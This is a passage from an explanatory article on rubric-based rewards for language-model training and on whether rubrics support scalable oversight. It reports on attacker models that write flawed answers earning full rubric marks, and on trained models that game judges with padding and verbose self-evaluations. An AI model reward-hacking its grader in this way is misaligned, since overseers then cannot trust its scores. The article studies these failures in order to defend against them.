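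One weakness of ordinary dropout is that criteria can be redundant. If two criteria both ask for a clear explanation and each is dropped with probability one half, the requirement disappears at only a quarter of the steps. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together, so the requirement disappears at half of the steps. It beat ordinary dropout by 1.5 to 2.2 points on ResearchQA and by 0.8 to 2.8 on HealthBench. The 2.8-point gain comes from the 4B model and is measured against the weaker of two ordinary dropout runs. In the earlier pair of runs, ordinary dropout scored higher, at 26.2 compared with 25.1 for Block Dropout.

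No version of dropout can fill a rubric gap, because a random part of an incomplete rubric is still incomplete.

### Attacking the rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, published in October, look for gaps before a trained model can find them. Their system, RubricArmor, repeats these steps for each prompt:

1. An attacker model writes a response that should meet every criterion but has a serious defect.
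2. The judge grades the response. If it doesn't get full marks, the attack fails.
3. A quality judge checks that the defect is real and makes the response substantially worse.
4. A repair model revises the rubric to catch the defect, using a record of earlier attacks so that it doesn't undo earlier repairs.
5. The judge grades the response again. The system accepts the revision only if the response now loses marks and a reviewing model finds the other valid criteria intact.

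The loop ends after seven rounds, or sooner if several rounds in a row produce no accepted revision. In one of the paper's examples, a response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places the city in Asia. The first rubric checks only the name, so the response gets full marks until a repair adds a check on the location. The chest-pain rubric should fail the same way in the first round, when an attacker recommends the harmful dose.

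Roy and colleagues and Tkachenko and colleagues used attacks of this kind earlier. Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested how much the written attack contributes. On nine sets of paired responses, RubricArmor's rubrics picked the better response 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for Chasing the Tail, the best competing method, and 70.1% for rubrics written straight from the prompt. RubricArmor's accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects without writing a response, and to 72.8% when it wrote a compliant response without a deliberate defect. On JudgeBench, the average rubric grew only from 4.4 criteria to 4.7, so the gain came from better criteria rather than longer lists.

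They then trained three small models with rubrics for 2,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. RubricArmor's rubrics came first in 13 of 15 comparisons with four other ways of writing rubrics, though by only 0.1 to 1.6 points. RubricArmor also led every comparison that corrected for length or formatting, which the authors call indirect evidence of less reward hacking. In those comparisons, GPT-4.1 chose between answers without seeing the training rubric, so the gains aren't limited to higher rubric scores. But a win rate doesn't distinguish between a model that exploited its judge less often and one that learned more from better criteria.

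Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the attacker, the quality judge and the repair model, so a defect that it doesn't recognise will survive every round. The attacks are also a special case because they need full marks. The trained model in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run met only about 43% of its rubric by weight, and it gained a few points at a time by making its answers longer. An attacker looking for one serious defect in an answer with a perfect score might never produce that pattern.

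### Changing the rubric during training

A team can also revise the rubric after seeing how the trained model exploits it. He et al. (2025) noticed models adding verbose self-evaluations that fooled the judge, so they added criteria that penalise tricks of this kind. Those criteria stay fixed, so they cover only the tricks that someone has already noticed.

OnlineRubrics (2025), a method by Rezaei and colleagues, draws new criteria from comparisons between pairs of responses during training. DR Tulu (2025), a project that trains models to write research reports, also uses rubrics that evolve during training. Wang and colleagues mention its negative constraints as another defence. As Mahmoud and colleagues summarise the argument for both approaches, a rubric written in advance can miss failures that emerge only as the model changes.

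This fits the pattern in the medical runs. The untrained model's answers were about 2,100 characters long, so a rubric author who read them would have had no reason to penalise padding. A model that compared one of those answers with one from late in training would almost certainly notice the padding, and might add the criterion "leaves out conditions unrelated to the question". This would also be an absence criterion, which the original rubrics lacked.

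Updating the rubric has its own risks. The model that writes the new criteria has to recognise the fault, and it may prefer the long answer for the same reasons the judge did. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that a model can find a new shortcut within 100 steps, so occasional updates may come too late. Scores under different rubrics aren't comparable, so the developer needs a fixed outside test to tell whether the model is still improving. This could be a held-out set of prompts that people or a stronger judge grade without the current rubric.

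## Whether rubrics help people oversee models more capable than themselves

Saying what a good answer must do is often easier than producing one. A town councillor who can't design a bridge can still require it to carry a 40-tonne lorry. Rubrics might let people oversee AI models in the same way. People would list the requirements for an answer they couldn't write themselves, and a judge weaker than the model being graded would check the answer against them one at a time.

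Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the wider problem of supervising models more capable than their supervisors, who may be people or other models. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) includes recursive reward modelling among the proposed solutions. Jan Leike and colleagues proposed this scheme in 2018. Models that have learned to predict human preferences give feedback to other models, and each generation helps to train a more capable one. A related idea from the same period, factored cognition, splits a hard question into parts small enough for someone to answer without seeing the rest.

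A rubric applies factored cognition to grading, especially when the judge checks each criterion in a separate call, but it usually splits the task only once. If a criterion is too hard to check, a judge using an ordinary rubric has to guess, whereas factored cognition would split the criterion again and recursive reward modelling would bring in another model to help.

The argument for oversight by rubric has four premises:

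1. The authors know which criteria matter.
2. The judge can check each criterion without the stronger model's skill.
3. The criteria cover the serious errors.
4. All this remains true when the model trains on the scores.

To catch an error, the rubric must cover it and the judge must recognise it. If a rubric covers 80% of serious errors and the judge recognises 90% of those, together they catch 72%. Training then rewards the model for making the other 28% when they appear in answers that score well.

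### A medical answer that corrects the rubric

In 2000, American paediatricians advised parents not to give peanuts to babies at high risk of allergy until the age of three. A large trial in 2015 found that giving these babies peanut early greatly reduces their risk of peanut allergy, and the official advice reversed. A rubric written in 2005 could have given 5 points for "advises waiting until age three". A model that had worked out the right answer ten years early would have lost those points, and training on the rubric would have taught it the wrong advice.

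The check of HealthBench Professional described earlier found that about 3% of the medical criteria contradicted a clinical guideline. An error rate that low does little harm while models are much worse than the rubric's authors. It matters more as they improve. Assume that 3% of criteria are wrong, and that the model's mistakes are independent of the authors'. When the model and a criterion conflict, the chance that the criterion is at fault depends on how often the model errs:

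| Model's error rate | Conflicts in which the criterion is wrong |
|---|---|
| 20% | 11% |
| 5% | 37% |
| 1% | 75% |

In the last row, the criterion is right and the model wrong in 0.97 × 0.01, or about 1%, of cases, while the reverse happens in 0.03 × 0.99, or about 3%. Grading with a fixed rubric always counts the criterion as right, so it becomes less reliable as the model becomes more accurate than the people who wrote the rubric.

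One remedy is to let a response include evidence against a criterion and have a person review the dispute. A physician who didn't know about the peanut trial could still read the trial. But a model rewarded for successful disputes could learn to write persuasive false ones.

People's knowledge is more reliable when the criteria concern what they want. Someone planning a walking tour for elderly visitors knows that the visitors need rest breaks, however good the model is at planning routes. This fits Zhang and colleagues' RubricBench result that judges did better with human criteria than with criteria they wrote themselves. Criteria about purpose, budget and acceptable risk are therefore the safest to leave to an author less capable than the model, and factual criteria are the least safe.

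### Lin's examination study

The strongest evidence that a cheap judge can apply a rubric comes from *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026). Lin took 24 open-ended questions from three Taiwanese national examinations, covering eight subjects, including chemistry, civics and English. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model, read the examination documents once and extracted the questions and rubrics. The rubrics include any criteria and levels, and the official answer where the examiners published one.

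GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model, and Claude Sonnet 5, a mid-sized one, answered the questions at low, medium and high reasoning effort, which produced six answer sheets. Lin added a blank sheet and a sheet of official answers. The same six model settings then graded all eight sheets three times, for 3,456 verdicts.

The choice of judge explained only 0.2% of the variance in scores, while the answer being graded explained 95.6%. Part of that 95.6% probably reflects differences between questions, since answers to easy questions score well whichever model writes them. Raising a model's reasoning effort increased the scores its answers earned by up to 0.143 of full marks, but raising a judge's reasoning effort changed the scores it gave by at most 0.006. Two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, tested at six settings in total, gave nearly the same scores as the cheap judges.

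Lin then removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions and had the six original judges grade the sheets again. A higher intraclass correlation means more consistent judges:

| What the judge received | Intraclass correlation | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Official answer, criteria and levels | 0.880 | – |
| Official answer only | 0.888 | +0.016 |
| Neither | 0.628 | +0.074 |
| Criteria and levels only | not tested | – |

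Removing the criteria made no measurable difference. Removing the official answer as well made the judges less consistent and more generous, and their reasoning effort began to matter. The scores still separated the answer sheets as well as before on a mathematics question and a civics question that the judges could work out for themselves, but the separation fell to about a third of its former size on questions that a judge could check only against the official answer.

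Lin concludes that with a rubric, and above all its official answer, grading doesn't depend on the judge's intelligence. This is useful for examinations, but a weak supervisor of a strong model doesn't have the official answer, and if somebody did, there would be less need for the strong model. The supervisor's situation matches the untested row of the table, where the judge has a list of requirements but no answer to compare with.

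Three of the 12 questions, all writing tasks, come close to testing whether rubrics help people oversee models more capable than themselves, because the examiners had published criteria but no official answer. The judges scored the six models' essays within 0.04 of one another, whatever guidance they had. The essays may have been equally good, or the judges may have been unable to tell them apart.

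No human examiner graded the answers, so Lin's results measure consistency rather than correctness. The judges gave the blank sheet zero every time and the official answers 0.990 on average, but recognising a copy of the official answer is the easiest test of a judge. The same six settings wrote and graded the answers, so the judges as a group were no weaker than the models they graded. The closest case to a weaker judge overseeing a stronger model was Luna at low effort, whose own answers averaged 0.790, grading Luna at high effort, whose answers averaged 0.934. Lin's results don't show how much weaker a judge could be before it failed.

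### A proof by another route

A mathematics teacher wants a proof that the first $n$ odd numbers add up to $n^2$, and expects a proof by induction. The rubric has three criteria: a check that the claim holds for $n = 1$, an explicit assumption that it holds for $n$, and a step from $n$ to $n+1$. A model instead writes the sum forwards and then backwards underneath. Each of the $n$ columns adds up to $2n$, so twice the sum is $2n^2$ and the sum is $n^2$. Its proof is correct but fails all three criteria.

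A false proof can meet all three. The classic example claims that all horses are the same colour:

1. One horse is the same colour as itself.
2. Assume that any $n$ horses share a colour.
3. Take $n+1$ horses. The first $n$ share a colour and so do the last $n$. The two groups overlap, so all $n+1$ match.

The step fails when $n = 1$, because two groups of one horse don't overlap. A judge that only looks for the three parts will give full marks.

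The rubric's author could replace the list with "every step follows from the ones before". Under that criterion the first proof passes and the second fails, but the judge now has to understand the mathematics. Criteria that are easy to check tend to describe one route to the answer, and applying criteria that allow any route takes much of the skill that the rubric was supposed to replace. Writing a mathematical proof in a formal language avoids this problem, because a program can then check every step. A person must still confirm that the formal statement matches the original question, but that is much easier than checking the proof.

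Most subjects have no such program, and weak judges there can miss differences in quality. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) used rubrics in three areas of writing to compare work by human experts with work by the model Muse Spark 1.1. Strong judges rated the experts' work higher, and rubrics tuned for one strong judge also worked for another. A weak judge with the same kind of rubric could not detect the difference.

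In other work, good criteria have carried over to smaller judges. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) tested a bank of learned criteria on RubricBench with five judges, including a smaller model and one from a different family. The judges averaged 80.6% accuracy with the criteria and 57.4% without a rubric. Whether criteria carry over may depend on the material. Almost any judge can see whether an email includes unrequested extras, but it is hard to list the ways expert prose differs from competent prose.

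### A research plan with an unlisted flaw

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to plan research, a task that few people can judge quickly. Llama 4 Maverick extracted research goals from published papers, each with 15 criteria and a reference plan. Claude Sonnet 4 then chose the best goal from each paper and cut its criteria to 10. The machine learning set alone had 6,872 training goals.

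The model in training, a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, received only the goal. The judge, a frozen copy of the model from before training, also received the rubric and the reference plan. For each criterion, the judge had to list which of seven general guidelines the relevant part of the plan broke, such as "no overlooked flaws" and "cost and effort efficient". The criterion counted as met only if the list was empty.

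Twenty-five machine learning experts compared the trained and untrained models' plans for 100 goals, with three experts per goal, and preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time. They also rated 84% of the criteria as at least necessary for a good plan. So a judge no stronger than the model being trained can provide a useful reward.

However, the rubrics came from papers whose authors had already solved the problem, so the model that wrote the criteria had hindsight that a supervisor facing a new question would lack. The experts' 84% also measures whether the listed criteria belong, not whether any are missing.

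One published rubric shows the difficulty. It grades plans for a system that improves the instructions language models receive for using software tools. The criteria ask for a fully automated system that learns by trial and error, explores a wide range of uses, and works with many tools. A plan could meet all ten criteria with a system that repeatedly calls live tools, including one that deletes files and one that sends payments. The criteria on automation and trial and error would even favour it. The general guideline "no overlooked flaws" would apply, but the judge would have to find the flaw unaided. A rubric author who had thought of the danger could have added a one-line criterion to cover it.

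An experiment by Alexander (2026), in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, gives the closest evidence on flaws of this kind. Alexander took a finished data project that scored well on a 26-item rubric and made seven copies, each with one planted fault. Seven models graded every copy three times. These are the average percentage scores for the original and five of the copies:

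| Copy | All seven judges | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault added | 95 | 82 | 100 |
| Data invented but described as real | 14 | 0 | 100 |
| Adjustment missing from the model but claimed in the paper | 90 | 77 | 100 |
| Main result wrong in the headline | 92 | 82 | 100 |
| Tests that check nothing | 92 | 80 | 100 |
| Paper claims to estimate cause, model shows only association | 93 | 85 | 100 |

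Only the invented data changed the scores much, and it was the only fault for which the rubric set the whole score to 0. Haiku missed even the invented data. For the other faults, the table doesn't show whether the judge failed to notice the fault or the rubric barely penalised it. The criterion on results carries 10 of the 108 points, so a judge that gave no marks for it would lower the score by only 9 percentage points. A wrong main result deserves a larger penalty, but someone would have had to write that into the rubric in advance.

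### Training when no stronger judge exists

With training, the plans from Goel and colleagues' model became more thorough and more complicated. Experts preferred them to the untrained model's plans for meeting the stated requirements (77% of comparisons) and for soundness (73%), but preferred the untrained model's plans for feasibility and clarity. The judge's grades did not reflect the added complexity. The judge rated the plans as increasingly efficient in cost and effort, while Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger judge, rated them as less efficient.

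From about step 120, the two judges' overall scores also began to diverge, so Goel and colleagues used the model from step 100. They could make that choice only because a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4, was available. They point out that anyone training the world's most capable model would have no stronger model to consult and would need human experts to do the checking. Their experts spent 225 hours on a single comparison at the end of the project, which suggests how much expert time it would take to repeat it at every checkpoint.

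Goel and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a judge of its own size. The share of criteria that its plans met, as graded by Claude Sonnet 4, rose from 12.0% to 21.7%. With the 30-billion-parameter judge it reached 23.3%, but that run had twice as many training steps, so the larger judge may have contributed very little. *EvoLM* (2026) used a 1.7-billion-parameter judge to train a model to write rubrics, and the rubrics also helped larger judges that were not used in the training. With them, an 8-billion-parameter judge scored 62.4% on RewardBench-2, a test for judges, compared with 39.7% with rubrics that a model wrote from a prompt without that training.

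Goel and colleagues' results are more encouraging than those of the medical runs in the last section, where a panel judging without the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers. The 750-word limit on the final plan may have helped, because the easiest way to meet more criteria is to write more.

### Weak critics

A weak supervisor could also give advice without giving a verdict. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a strong model answers a question, a weak one criticises the answer, and the strong one revises it. The critic doesn't have to know the right answer to point out that a condition is missing or that the answer should cover an extreme case. Such comments work much like general rubric criteria.

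The critic solved 40% of 60 competition mathematics problems on its own, and the strong model solved 71.7%. After the critic's comments, the strong model solved 75%, a gain of two problems. Jin and colleagues also gave the models 16 attempts per question and counted a question as solved if any attempt succeeded. For a 14-billion-parameter model with a 3.8-billion-parameter critic, this raised accuracy from 83.8% to 90.4% on hard science questions and from 77.8% to 90.8% on instruction following.

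Much of the second gain may come from having another try. When Jin and colleagues reused critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, instruction following still reached 88.0%. On the science questions, reusing such critiques gave 83.3%, slightly below the score of the model with no critic, so the content of the critique did matter there. Jin and colleagues did not test the strong model revising without a critique.

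In Alexander's experiment, the six models other than Haiku 4.5 averaged 78% after two rounds of feedback on the 26 criteria and 74% when they revised without feedback. Feedback from weaker judges generally did not improve stronger writers' work. GPT-6 Sol's projects finished at 91% with Haiku as the judge and 95% with Opus 5.5.

Jin and colleagues then trained the strong models on the weak critiques, keeping a critique only if it was relevant and the revised answer was correct. Checking correctness requires known answers, which Lin's judges also depended on. Accuracy on 121 held-out science questions rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% but ended at 39.3%. The method shows that a weak model can give a strong one useful guidance, but not yet that it can do so when nobody can tell whether the revision is better.

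### Confirmation bias

People who supervise a model usually know that it is good, which affects how they read its answers. Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people four two-option questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. Participants could consult a chatbot that they knew was right most of the time but not always. It was right on three of each person's four questions.

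Participants were right about 56% of the time before consulting the chatbot and 71% afterwards, but they would have been right 75% of the time if they had always accepted its answer. They moved towards the chatbot's answer less when it was wrong, so they had some ability to notice errors. In a second study, people became more confident in a model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

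This sets a standard that rubrics must also meet. Let $e$ be the share of the model's answers that are wrong, $d$ the share of wrong answers that the supervisor rejects, and $f$ the share of right answers that the supervisor rejects by mistake. On a question with two options, checking beats trusting the model only if

$$d\,e > f\,(1-e)$$

The chatbot in the study had $e = 0.25$, so a supervisor had to be more than three times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one to be more accurate than someone who accepted every answer. If a model is wrong only 5% of the time, the ratio must exceed 19. A supervisor who catches 60% of that model's errors and wrongly rejects 5% of its right answers will be right 93% of the time, compared with 95% for accepting every answer. Where one missed error can be disastrous, catching it may be worth several false rejections, but accuracy counts both kinds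 of mistake equally.

Recchia and colleagues did not test rubrics, but the bias could easily affect them. A supervisor who writes criteria after reading an impressive answer is likely to list what it contains, and may decide a criterion was too strict if the answer fails it. Supervisors can limit both problems by writing a rubric before seeing any response, as the RubricBench annotators did, and reporting scores under both that rubric and any later version.

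In another part of the study, people saw the chatbot's arguments for both options before they talked to it. This made them more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, but not more accurate overall. A judge could do the same for each criterion, asking for the best case that the response meets it and the best case that it doesn't.

### A test of the whole argument

No published study seems to have tested whether rubrics work when their authors are weaker than the model being graded. One of the closest tests is in the Writer-R1 project, where Zhao and colleagues used criteria from a 4-billion-parameter model to guide revisions by much larger writing models. According to an automatic scorer, the small model's criteria worked as well as human-written ones for one version of DeepSeek-V3 and better for two later versions. But the small model had learned to write criteria from a larger model's criteria,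 and the writing models used them as advice. Nobody tested whether the criteria would expose a bad answer that a strong model presented well.

A direct test could work like this:

1. Experts establish the correct answers to several hundred difficult questions, at whatever cost, and keep them secret.
2. Non-specialists, and separately a small model, write a rubric for each question before seeing any response.
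3. A much stronger model writes two answers to each question, and the experts confirm that one of them contains a serious error. Some of the correct answers should take an unusual route, as in the proof about odd numbers.
4. A weak judge picks the better answer four times: without a rubric, with the weak authors' rubric, with a rubric by experts, and with the official answer.
5. The strong model trains on scores under the weak authors' rubric, and the experts compare its answers before and after.

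The main result would be how much of the experts' advantage the weak authors recover:

$$G = \frac{a_{\text{weak rubric}} - a_{\text{no rubric}}}{a_{\text{expert rubric}} - a_{\text{no rubric}}}$$

where each $a$ is the judge's accuracy. If the judge is right 60% of the time without a rubric, 72% with the weak authors' rubric and 90% with the experts', then $G$ is 0.4. With 400 pairs, the standard errors of these three accuracies would be about 2.4, 2.2 and 1.5 points, so the study could detect a gain of 12 points but not one of 2 or 3.

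Repeating the test with increasingly strong models writing the answers would be more informative than any single value of $G$. If $G$ stays near 0.4 as the models improve, weak rubric authors can keep contributing. If it falls towards zero, rubrics help only while their authors are close to the model's level. The judge without a rubric should get as much computation as the others, because extra computation alone can improve a verdict. The official-answer condition would also fill the gap in Lin's table by showing how much worse a judge does with good criteria but no official answer.
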